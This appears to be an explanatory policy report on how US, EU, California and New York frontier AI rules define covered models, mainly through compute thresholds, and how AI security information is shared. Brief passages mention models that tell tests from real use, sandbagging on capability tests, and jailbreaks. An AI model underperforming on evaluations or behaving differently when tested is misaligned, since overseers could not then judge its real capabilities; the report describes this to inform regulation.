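# Government rules on which frontier AI models are covered and how AI security information is shared

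## What these frameworks are for and how they came about

A frontier AI framework is a set of binding or voluntary rules that a government uses to oversee the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. The United States, the European Union, California and New York each have one. They differ considerably in scope and force, but the drafters of each must decide which models and companies it covers and how security information will reach the people who need it. Both decisions are harder than they look, partly because of the vocabulary.

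### Models, compute and flaws

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or working code. The output depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Some models do a single job, such as playing chess, while a general-purpose model does many, and other companies build products on top of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls a general-purpose model of this kind a foundation model and reserves the term "frontier model" for the most capable ones. Its examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, none of which would qualify today. By October 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude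 Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 to security teams, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the web page of its program for securing critical software.

Frontier models are defined by their position relative to other models, so which ones qualify changes every few months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term in this way, for AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on how a model compares with its peers, whether it could pose severe risks to public safety, or how much computing power went into it. It also includes the view that the whole idea is hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed numbers and a boundary that shifts with the tools and permissions people give a model as well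 as with the model itself.

In the most useful everyday sense, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. This relative definition is little help to a company lawyer, who has to know whether the rules cover a particular model on a particular day. Lawmakers therefore look for something they can count, and have most often used training compute.

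Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers normally use for fractions and very large values. Chip makers use the nearly identical abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second, which measures speed rather than the total amount of work. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine performing a billion operations per second would need about three billion years to complete that many.

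The EU, California and New York all write a compute figure into their laws, which has the advantage of being a definite criterion. But the link between compute and capability is weakening. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer.

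How a developer releases a model also matters. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers send in requests, which the company can log or refuse. It can also cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download and run them. This makes the model easier to adapt and study, but Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also strip out the safeguards. Once copies have been downloaded, nobody can take them back. The same article cites an estimate from the UK government's AI testing institute that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, defenders who get an early warning about a closed model's capabilities have about that long to prepare before a freely downloadable model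 can do the same things.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. An exploit is a working method for doing so, and a patch is corrected code that fixes the flaw. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Flaws can go unnoticed for many years, since finding them used to take rare skill. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that much other software uses to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching it. Another flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

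After a software flaw is found, someone has to write a patch, and then every organization that runs the software has to install it. Until they do, an accurate description of the flaw gives attackers much of what they need to exploit it, so it matters a lot who learns of the flaw and in what order.

### Four kinds of security information

There are at least four bodies of AI security information, with different owners and audiences. People who discuss AI security often treat them as one body that companies either share or keep to themselves.

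The most familiar kind of AI security information concerns flaws found with AI in ordinary software, such as an operating system or a payments program. Whoever ran the model holds the information, whether that is the AI developer, a security firm or a bank checking its own systems. The software's maintainers need it first, because only they can write the official fix. The hospitals, utilities and banks that must install the fix need it next, and the public can learn of it later. For flaws that still had no patch in April 2026, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a digital fingerprint that outsiders can later use to confirm what the company knew on that date. They cannot work out the flaw from the hash.

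Attacks on AI models and their developers are another matter. A thief may go after the weights. Someone may slip poisoned material into the training data, or work out a prompt that talks a model out of its safeguards, which people in the field call a jailbreak. The developer under attack usually knows most about it. Rival developers need to know as well, since a trick that works on one company's model may work on another's, and so do the security agencies if the attacker is a foreign state. Rivals do not naturally tell each other such things. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to do it anyway, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. (The Forum files jailbreaks under "vulnerabilities", which invites confusion with flaws in ordinary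 software. A jailbreak report is no use to a bank's patching team.)

In August 2026 OpenAI gave details of how autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had coordinated during an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Information about incidents caused by AI models tends to be split between the developer, who has records of what the model did, and the victim, who can see the damage. Neither can explain the event alone. The victim needs the developer's information immediately to contain the harm, while a regulator needs information from both, somewhat later, to judge whether the same thing will happen again.

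Findings about dangerous capabilities concern harm that has not happened. The developer's own testers usually make them before release, when hardly anyone outside the company has used the model, but the people who need them are government officials and whoever would have to defend against misuse. The findings are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result is much harder to pass on and act on than a report of a bug in a specific line of code. The tests have also become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a developer may honestly report finding no dangerous capability when there is one.

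Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust, while reporting is a company's obligation to notify an authority of a specific event. The Forum thinks near misses and odd signals should be shared voluntarily. It also warns that companies will say less in a sharing group if joining it can create a legal duty to report. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, which helps explain its preference for narrow duties. The warning is still plausible, because a company's lawyers would advise saying less whatever the Forum thought.

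### How a threshold and a channel fit together

A threshold is the measured value above which a rule covers a model or a company. It determines who has obligations or, if the framework is voluntary, who is invited. A channel is the arrangement through which developers, the government and the operators of important systems share information, and it determines what they share.

Suppose a developer is testing a new model a month before release. The testers give it the code of a payments program that hundreds of banks use. The model finds a flaw that would let an outsider redirect transfers, and it writes a working exploit. The developer has to tell the maker of the program about the flaw, and then the banks, before word gets out. The government will also want to know what the model can do before anyone can buy access to it, because the model might find and exploit flaws in similar programs even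 after this one is patched.

The coverage threshold determines whether a company must report a security flaw to the government. The report is useful only if someone in the sharing channel can confirm that the flaw is real, recognize when other researchers have already reported it, and reach organizations such as small regional banks with little or no security staff.

A framework needs both a threshold for which models are covered and a channel for sharing security information. With only a threshold, officials can list the worrying models, but banks still learn about security flaws from the news. A channel alone mostly attracts developers who would have come forward anyway, because the others have no duty to report. A voluntary framework has some of this weakness even with a threshold. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial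 Intelligence* (2026) that the current federal arrangement will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

The rules on which models are covered and the rules on sharing security information do not need to have the same scope. A flaw in bank software is just as dangerous when a model below the threshold finds it. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly keeps the two separate. It provides for a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, that handles software flaws regardless of which model found them, and for a classified test that the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The two overlap where Trump tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools,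 including, where appropriate, the covered frontier models that worry the government most.

### From the 2023 order to the 2026 order

Governments built these frameworks in under three years:

- On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which Trump rescinded on January 20, 2025.
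- In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the European Commission's powers to enforce it.
- In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a policy program in which Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) found a strong emphasis on export controls, intellectual property and national security screening.
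- In the last four months of 2025 California and then New York enacted frontier AI laws, after a group of scholars had advised California's governor on where to set thresholds and how to collect reports of harm.
- On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.
- On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

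Mythos Preview led fairly directly to the June order. Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. It gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and disclosed that it had been discussing the model's capabilities with US officials. That same week, in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model's risks, according to two sources in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* lists the heads of Citigroup and Morgan Stanley among those called. JPMorganChase was the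 only bank among the launch partners, and much of the rest of the industry was warned through the meeting.

For a few weeks, strict rules seemed possible. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that on May 6 Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, talked of releasing new models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The White House then planned a signing ceremony for May 21 but called it off at the last minute, amid objections from technology executives and doubts among the president and his advisers. The order Trump signed in June does not require companies to share anything about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted.

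The order does not mention Mythos by name, but the sequence of events and what officials and analysts were saying at the time make a strong case that Mythos triggered it. The think tank CSIS treats the connection as obvious in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had similar abilities and a similarly restricted release, kept up the pressure. But CSIS doubts that Mythos changed the administration's general approach much, since most of the big developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. Mythos explains why an order came in June 2026 and why it is about cybersecurity, but not why it is voluntary.

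Trump's order focuses more narrowly on cybersecurity than Biden's did. Biden's order, issued two and a half years before Mythos, named three examples of danger: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and models that evade human control. Under Trump's order, the government's test measures only the danger from software flaws. The Congressional Research Service sees this as a sign of a wider shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security.

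The administration has since built on the June order through voluntary agreements with AI companies. In early August it settled a framework with the leading developers and kept the text private, as Nolan reported. On September 29 Trump and a group of technology executives signed a further accord, which includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

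## Choosing what the threshold should measure

Frontier AI laws usually use training compute as a proxy for how capable a model is, but drafters could instead use the cost of training, the model's results on tests of dangerous skills, its number of users, its developer's revenue or research budget, or how far it is from the best current model. For each measure, drafters need to know whether a developer can work out the figure before training starts, whether an outsider can check it, how closely it tracks the danger, and how easily a company can keep it artificially low.

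None of the six measures does well on every criterion. The ones that track danger most closely tend to become available late and are hard to check, while the early ones track it only loosely.

### The California report on scope

Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2025 report advised California's governor, group possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its effect on the public. Regulation outside AI has precedents for each. For example, American workplace rules excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records, and makers of children's products must meet a lead limit, which laboratories test for. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

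The main advice is to start with the rule's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare startups can exempt firms with few staff or little revenue. If it fears a particular misuse, it should test models for the relevant skill. If it fears large-scale disruption from a model that everyone depends on, it should look at how widely people use the model. Laws that rely on compute tend to blur these purposes because they use compute as a proxy for capability, misuse and downstream harm all at once.

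A developer can estimate training compute while it is still budgeting for a model. It learns test results only after training and user numbers only after release, when it is too late to ask it to handle its training data differently. Outsiders also need some way to check the figure. The report points to an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

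The report cautions against general tests of company size. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could all look small by head count, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build a very influential model. The same test would cover a huge firm in another industry that was only trying AI out. The report finds risk tests and user numbers promising but not ready, because there was no agreement on which risk tests to trust and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people run it. It recommends never using compute as the only measure and considers it most useful as an easy first screen. The report also recommends that laws let officials replace the measure itself, not just change the threshold number. Drafters can easily overlook this power, but the record since 2024 suggests it matters more than getting the first number right.

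### Measures close to the harm

The most direct approach is to test the model for the skill that worries the government. For cybersecurity, testers might give it software with known flaws and see whether it finds them and writes working exploits. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, rated eleven possible measures and put capability tests above compute for tracking risk. They also listed reasons for caution. Testers can show that a model has a skill much more easily than that it lacks one. Slight changes in a prompt's wording can change the result substantially, and a company can choose convenient tests or train a model to do badly on them (sandbagging). Results also depend on how much computing power the model gets while answering, so a capability threshold has to specify a generous allowance, or the tests will understate what a determined user could get out of the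 model.

A worse problem arises when the developer runs the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if discovering a dangerous property brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. This incentive could do damage because much of what the public knows about these models comes from developers' research. The incentive is weaker if officials do the testing, as the National Security Agency does under Trump's order, but then the government needs skilled testers and access to the model.

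Counting users avoids these difficulties because a company would struggle to hide its customers without losing them. The number of users is a fairly good measure of the danger of accidents and of heavy dependence on one model, but a poor measure of other dangers. For example, a user threshold would have missed Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it to only about fifty organizations. It would also miss a model stolen before release.

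A rule can also define the frontier relative to the best current models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The main attraction is that the threshold rises as models improve, without anyone amending the rule. But it covers more models when progress is fast, because last year's best score is then further below this year's. Developers cannot know the threshold in advance, because it depends on what their rivals release. It also misses a specialized model that is dangerous in one field but mediocre in general. Brundage and colleagues offer the definition for research and policy discussion, and they grant that proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

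Training cost is much closer to compute than to any of these, because most of it is the price of computing. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips and excluding staff. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, so a threshold fixed in FLOP gradually covers smaller developers, which a threshold fixed in dollars avoids. For this reason, the sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, added a $100 million cost test to its compute test. Dollar thresholds are harder to apply consistently, however, because costs vary with chip discounts and with how efficiently a company uses its machines. New York included a cost floor in its law and then removed it in March 2026, as Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving.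 Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made their case for compute when the largest training runs were still around 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. It has six premises:

1. Models trained with more compute have lower loss, meaning that they make smaller errors in predicting data. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws.
2. Models with lower loss can usually do more.
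3. More capable models carry more risk, because they are more useful to attackers and because more people come to rely on them.
4. A developer can calculate compute cheaply, even before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model.
5. A developer that cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, so evasion defeats its own purpose.
6. Compute costs money, so a line drawn in compute spares small firms.

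They concluded that compute is a good way to pick out models for closer study, but that the precautions a developer must take should be based on later capability tests and risk assessments, because compute is a poor basis for setting them.

Heim and Koessler acknowledged that the steps from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are all approximate. Some skills appear suddenly as models grow, and on a few tasks larger models did worse for a time. Risk also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society defends itself, which cannot be measured from the model alone. They called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and argued for using it mostly because it can be measured early and cheaply and can be verified. According to Caputo (2025), compute let government officials track chips, see which companies were scaling up, and roughly predict what the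 next model would be able to do.

The argument also depended on two assumptions about how developers would keep training models. The first was that nearly all the compute goes into pre-training, the long opening phase in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler estimated that later training usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, so they advised regulators to count only pre-training. The second was that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would weaken gradually. About a month after Heim and Koessler revised their paper, OpenAI released o1, which made both assumptions harder to defend.

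### How the link to capability has weakened

o1 owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. By mid-2025 observers put this and other late training at 10 to 20 percent of the total, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. A regulator who had followed the 2024 advice would have recorded about half the total.

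Counting compute from every training stage corrects the total but doesn't make it a reliable proxy for capability. The capability gained per operation of reinforcement learning seems to vary widely. Ord notes that xAI used around 10^26 FLOP of it for Grok 4 without an obvious leap in performance. On the other hand, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes cases in which a very small amount of extra training taught a model to reason at length and improved it significantly. If the gains vary this much, total compute is a weaker indicator of a model's capability than it was when nearly all of it was used for pre-training.

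Developers and customers can also make a model more capable by using more inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs. They can let it reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. Ord gives the worrying example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. A threshold based on training compute would not count the extra inference compute.

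Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this against public benchmark results. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP scored 70 percent using about 111,000 output tokens (short pieces of text). Models trained with a tenth as much compute used about 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 25 times as much inference, although these two token counts give a factor of about 14. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100.

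This exchange rate is close to the one in Ord's example, since a factor of 25 applied three times comes to a little under 16,000. The main disagreement is over how far a developer can push the trade. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Small models also had trouble catching up on some difficult tasks. In a comparison of two OpenAI open-weight models, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token on a scientific coding benchmark, though the smaller gained more on another test.

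This is decent evidence that training compute still sets a ceiling, but it offers security officials only limited reassurance. The compute figures for most closed models are estimates, and the analysis leaves out making repeated attempts and filtering for the best. Someone looking for a software exploit can use that method, because testing an exploit shows whether it works. Ord finds that extra inference helps most on tasks where the solution is easy to verify, and he expects people to concentrate very large amounts of it on a few important problems. An attacker may need only one success, so the small model does not have to match the large one in general.

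Distillation also breaks the link between training compute and ability. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the smaller model gains much of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Unless a law requires it, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count toward the smaller model's total. A company might even repeat the process in a loop, using extra inference to improve a model's answers, training a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, and starting again. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way until it could play at a professional level without search. Ord calls the same loop plausible but unproven for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds the conditions for it in place, since the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has been falling about 73-fold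 a year, but public data cannot show whether anyone has built such a loop.

Efficiency gains happen more slowly and make a fixed compute threshold both too narrow and too broad. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so capable models fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips also let more developers exceed it with models that are no longer remarkable. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when Biden adopted that threshold in 2023. Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

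Inspectors could verify compute, but at present they mostly don't. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud providers keep billing records that would help, although each provider sees only its own machines. Software can recognize AI training from a data center's activity with 95 percent accuracy when nobody is trying to hide it, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise the work.

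### What the filter argument can and cannot answer

Defenders of compute thresholds reasonably reply to much of this criticism that a threshold only decides which models get a closer look. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the threshold as a trigger that identifies a subset of models. Heim and Koessler compare it to how US environmental officials check a contaminant's concentration before ordering a full risk assessment. The first check can be crude because the full assessment corrects its errors.

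Using compute only to select models for a closer look is a good answer to the complaint that it covers harmless models, provided the closer look places little burden on developers. Heim and Koessler say that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Having to notify an agency and run some tests on a harmless model is a small burden for a company. If crossing the threshold also triggers audits and ongoing reporting duties, Maldonado's description of over-inclusion as a "compliance tax" is fair.

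This reply does not help with dangerous models below the threshold. Officials can use a second test to exempt a model that the filter wrongly caught, but they never apply that test to a model the filter missed. Most of the changes since 2024 cause the filter to miss models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen that is not sufficient on its own. Ord would also keep them, because the most capable models still tend to be the ones with the most compute behind them. That seems right, so officials need another way to cover models that the filter misses.

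### How developers can stay below the line

The broad methods are public knowledge. Ansari's later paper lists four from earlier research: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model instead of training a new one from the start, and relying on heavy inference. Distillation is another. A developer might also divide training across reporting boundaries, or read an unclear counting rule in its own favor. Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples of what such rules can leave unclear, such as whether a company should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or the compute it used on a training technique that failed.

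A regulator often won't be able to tell evasion from sensible engineering. Developers distill models because small models are cheaper to run, and they would do so even if no law mentioned compute. Heim and Koessler thought a compute threshold would be hard to circumvent because a developer who used less compute would get a weaker model. Their reasoning holds only while methods stay the same, and developers keep changing their methods.

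Drafters have responded in several ways, each with a cost:

- They can count more. The EU AI Act's explanatory text includes compute from fine-tuning and from generating artificial data, which closes obvious gaps but makes the sum harder to do and to check.
- They can set a separate limit for later training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name compute thresholds. One would prohibit later-stage training above 10^23 FLOP as well as total training above 10^24.
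- They can add a lower line for certain models. Ord suggests covering models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and also models above perhaps 10^24 that have had training for long reasoning, though he warns that this blurs the clear boundary that made compute attractive.
- They can name distilled models in the law. New York did so at first, and its March 2026 amendments took the provision out in favor of California's wording.
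- They can leave a margin. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the line about ten times lower than current models would justify, to allow for later improvements to models that developers have already trained. This brings in more harmless models.

Rules can also let officials designate a model below the threshold as covered. The EU gives its regulator this power, and a scientific panel can alert the regulator to such models. Designation is the only one of these responses that does not require drafters to predict how developers will train models next year.

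### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan see the problems with compute as a reason to stop measuring models at all. (Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper.) They think AI developers are much more like banks than drug makers. Officials can approve medicines product by product because a medicine changes little after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products change constantly and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

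They also argue that some serious dangers are not properties of any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a threshold. Rules about individual models would miss these dangers. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar view from their work on auditing. They argue that risk comes from software, hardware and how a company makes decisions, so auditors who examine only the model can draw the wrong conclusion.

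Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company would know well ahead that it qualifies. Legislators would seldom have to revise the test, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. The law also would not need to define a "new" model, which is hard when developers keep adjusting old ones. A covered company could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. Ord sees another advantage in covering companies, because a duty that begins with a product launch comes too late if developers increasingly improve their best models in private.

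A developer could evade a spending test by splitting its budget among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, usually by treating companies under common control as one. Because so few AI developers are candidates for coverage, one that tried this would probably stand out. Accountants can check total spending, but someone first has to decide which salaries and chips count as frontier research.

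The more serious objection to a test of AI research spending is that it misses dangerous models from companies that spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for a world in which dangerous capabilities have spread widely. In cybersecurity that world may be close, given the estimate that open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months. The California report's warning about company size applies in part. The spending test would not cover a large retailer experimenting with chatbots, but it could still miss a small developer with a very capable model. Revenue is an even weaker guide. It shows whether a company can afford to comply, but a laboratory with a dangerous model and no product has no revenue.

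According to Lawfare, a self-regulatory organization for AI that every frontier developer would have to join is under active consideration in the executive branch. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts.

### Comparing and combining the measures

With Heim and Koessler's 2024 ratings marked down where later work has overtaken them, the candidates compare as follows.

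| Measure | Known before training? | Can an outsider check it? | How well it tracks risk | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | In principle, from cloud records; in practice companies report their own figures | Roughly, and less well since 2024 | Distill, build on existing models, rely on inference, exploit unclear counting rules |
| Training cost | Yes, as a budget | Partly, from accounts | About as well as compute | Use favorable prices or book costs elsewhere |
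| Tested capability | No | Yes, with skilled testers and access to the model | Best of the six for misuse | Avoid looking, choose easy tests, underperform on purpose |
| Number of users | No | Partly; very hard for open-weight models | Well for accidents and dependence, badly for theft or restricted releases | Difficult without turning customers away |
| Company revenue or research spending | Yes | Yes, once the law defines what counts | Indirectly; research spending is the better guide | Split the money among affiliates |
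| Closeness to the best model | No; it depends on rivals | Yes, with agreed benchmarks | Well for general skill, badly for specialized models | Score low on the chosen benchmarks |

The best reason to combine measures is that companies would find it hard to game two at once. A model distilled to stay under a compute threshold still scores well on a capability test, and training a model to fail that test doesn't reduce the compute used to build it. Heim and Koessler recommended pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used ones.

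Timing is another reason. A company can tell from its compute and research spending a year ahead that it should prepare, but it cannot learn this from a test result. The test can then be used to add or remove particular models once they can be examined. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept such a mixture as a step toward their own scheme, in which a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP would take on duties for everything it does, including its security and its handling of employees.

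How a law combines its measures matters as much as which ones it uses. If a model or company has to exceed two thresholds, the law covers fewer of them and spares small firms, but it misses a dangerous model if either measure fails. If exceeding one threshold is enough, the law misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest the second arrangement for specialized dangers, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, and they raise the possibility of letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. For a framework mainly about security, this arrangement seems better as long as the exemptions are quick, because a company with a harmless model can ask for one, but nobody will apply on behalf of a dangerous model that the law has missed.

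## Setting a compute threshold and checking a model against it

Legislators who use training compute as a first filter have to choose a threshold, and developers have to work out whether their models meet it. The frontier AI laws of the EU, California, New York and South Korea all set their main threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Counting a model's compute is harder than choosing the threshold, because two engineers can in good faith calculate different totals for the same training run, and a model can reach the threshold months after its developer thought training was over.

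### The figures in law

| Framework | Figure | What crossing it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developer must report to the Commerce Department | Rescinded January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Creates a presumption that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class | In force; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
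| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23, plus certain kinds of output | Indicates that the model is general-purpose | Non-binding; published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Makes the model a "frontier model" | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26, following California | Makes the model a "frontier model" | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
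| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by presidential decree | Developer must assess and manage risks | In force since January 22, 2026 |

The American figures came first. The Executive Office of the President told the Commerce Secretary to define which models companies had to report and to keep the definition up to date, and the two figures applied only until the Secretary did so. The order does not include a reason for the much lower biological figure, but models of DNA and proteins are far smaller than chatbots, so a 10^26 threshold would probably have covered none of them.

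The same order covered data centers able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a data center would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about a month at the efficiency that real training runs achieve. The model and data center thresholds therefore described roughly the same activity. A US export rule of January 2025 also used the 10^26 threshold, to decide which model weights needed a license, but the government withdrew the rule that May.

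Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which, according to Mayer Brown (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows that the amendment did not change the compute threshold.

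The lower EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, and the Commission gives many exceptions, such as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, or one that only plays chess. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of the small models it had used as reference points were academic projects that the Act was not meant to cover.

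California's wording differs from the EU's in two ways. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts "integer or floating-point operations", as Biden's order did, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. The total must also include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original run, a question Biden's order left open. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, even before the total reaches it.

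### Estimating the compute of a training run

For most large language models a developer can get a decent estimate from two numbers, the count of parameters (the adjustable values in the model, mostly its weights) and the count of training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

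Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU rules but does not count as a frontier model under California's.

A model's parameter count alone is a poor guide to its training compute. The Commission used eight small models to justify its threshold of 10^23 FLOP. One had 3.8 billion parameters and came to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another had only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which put it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

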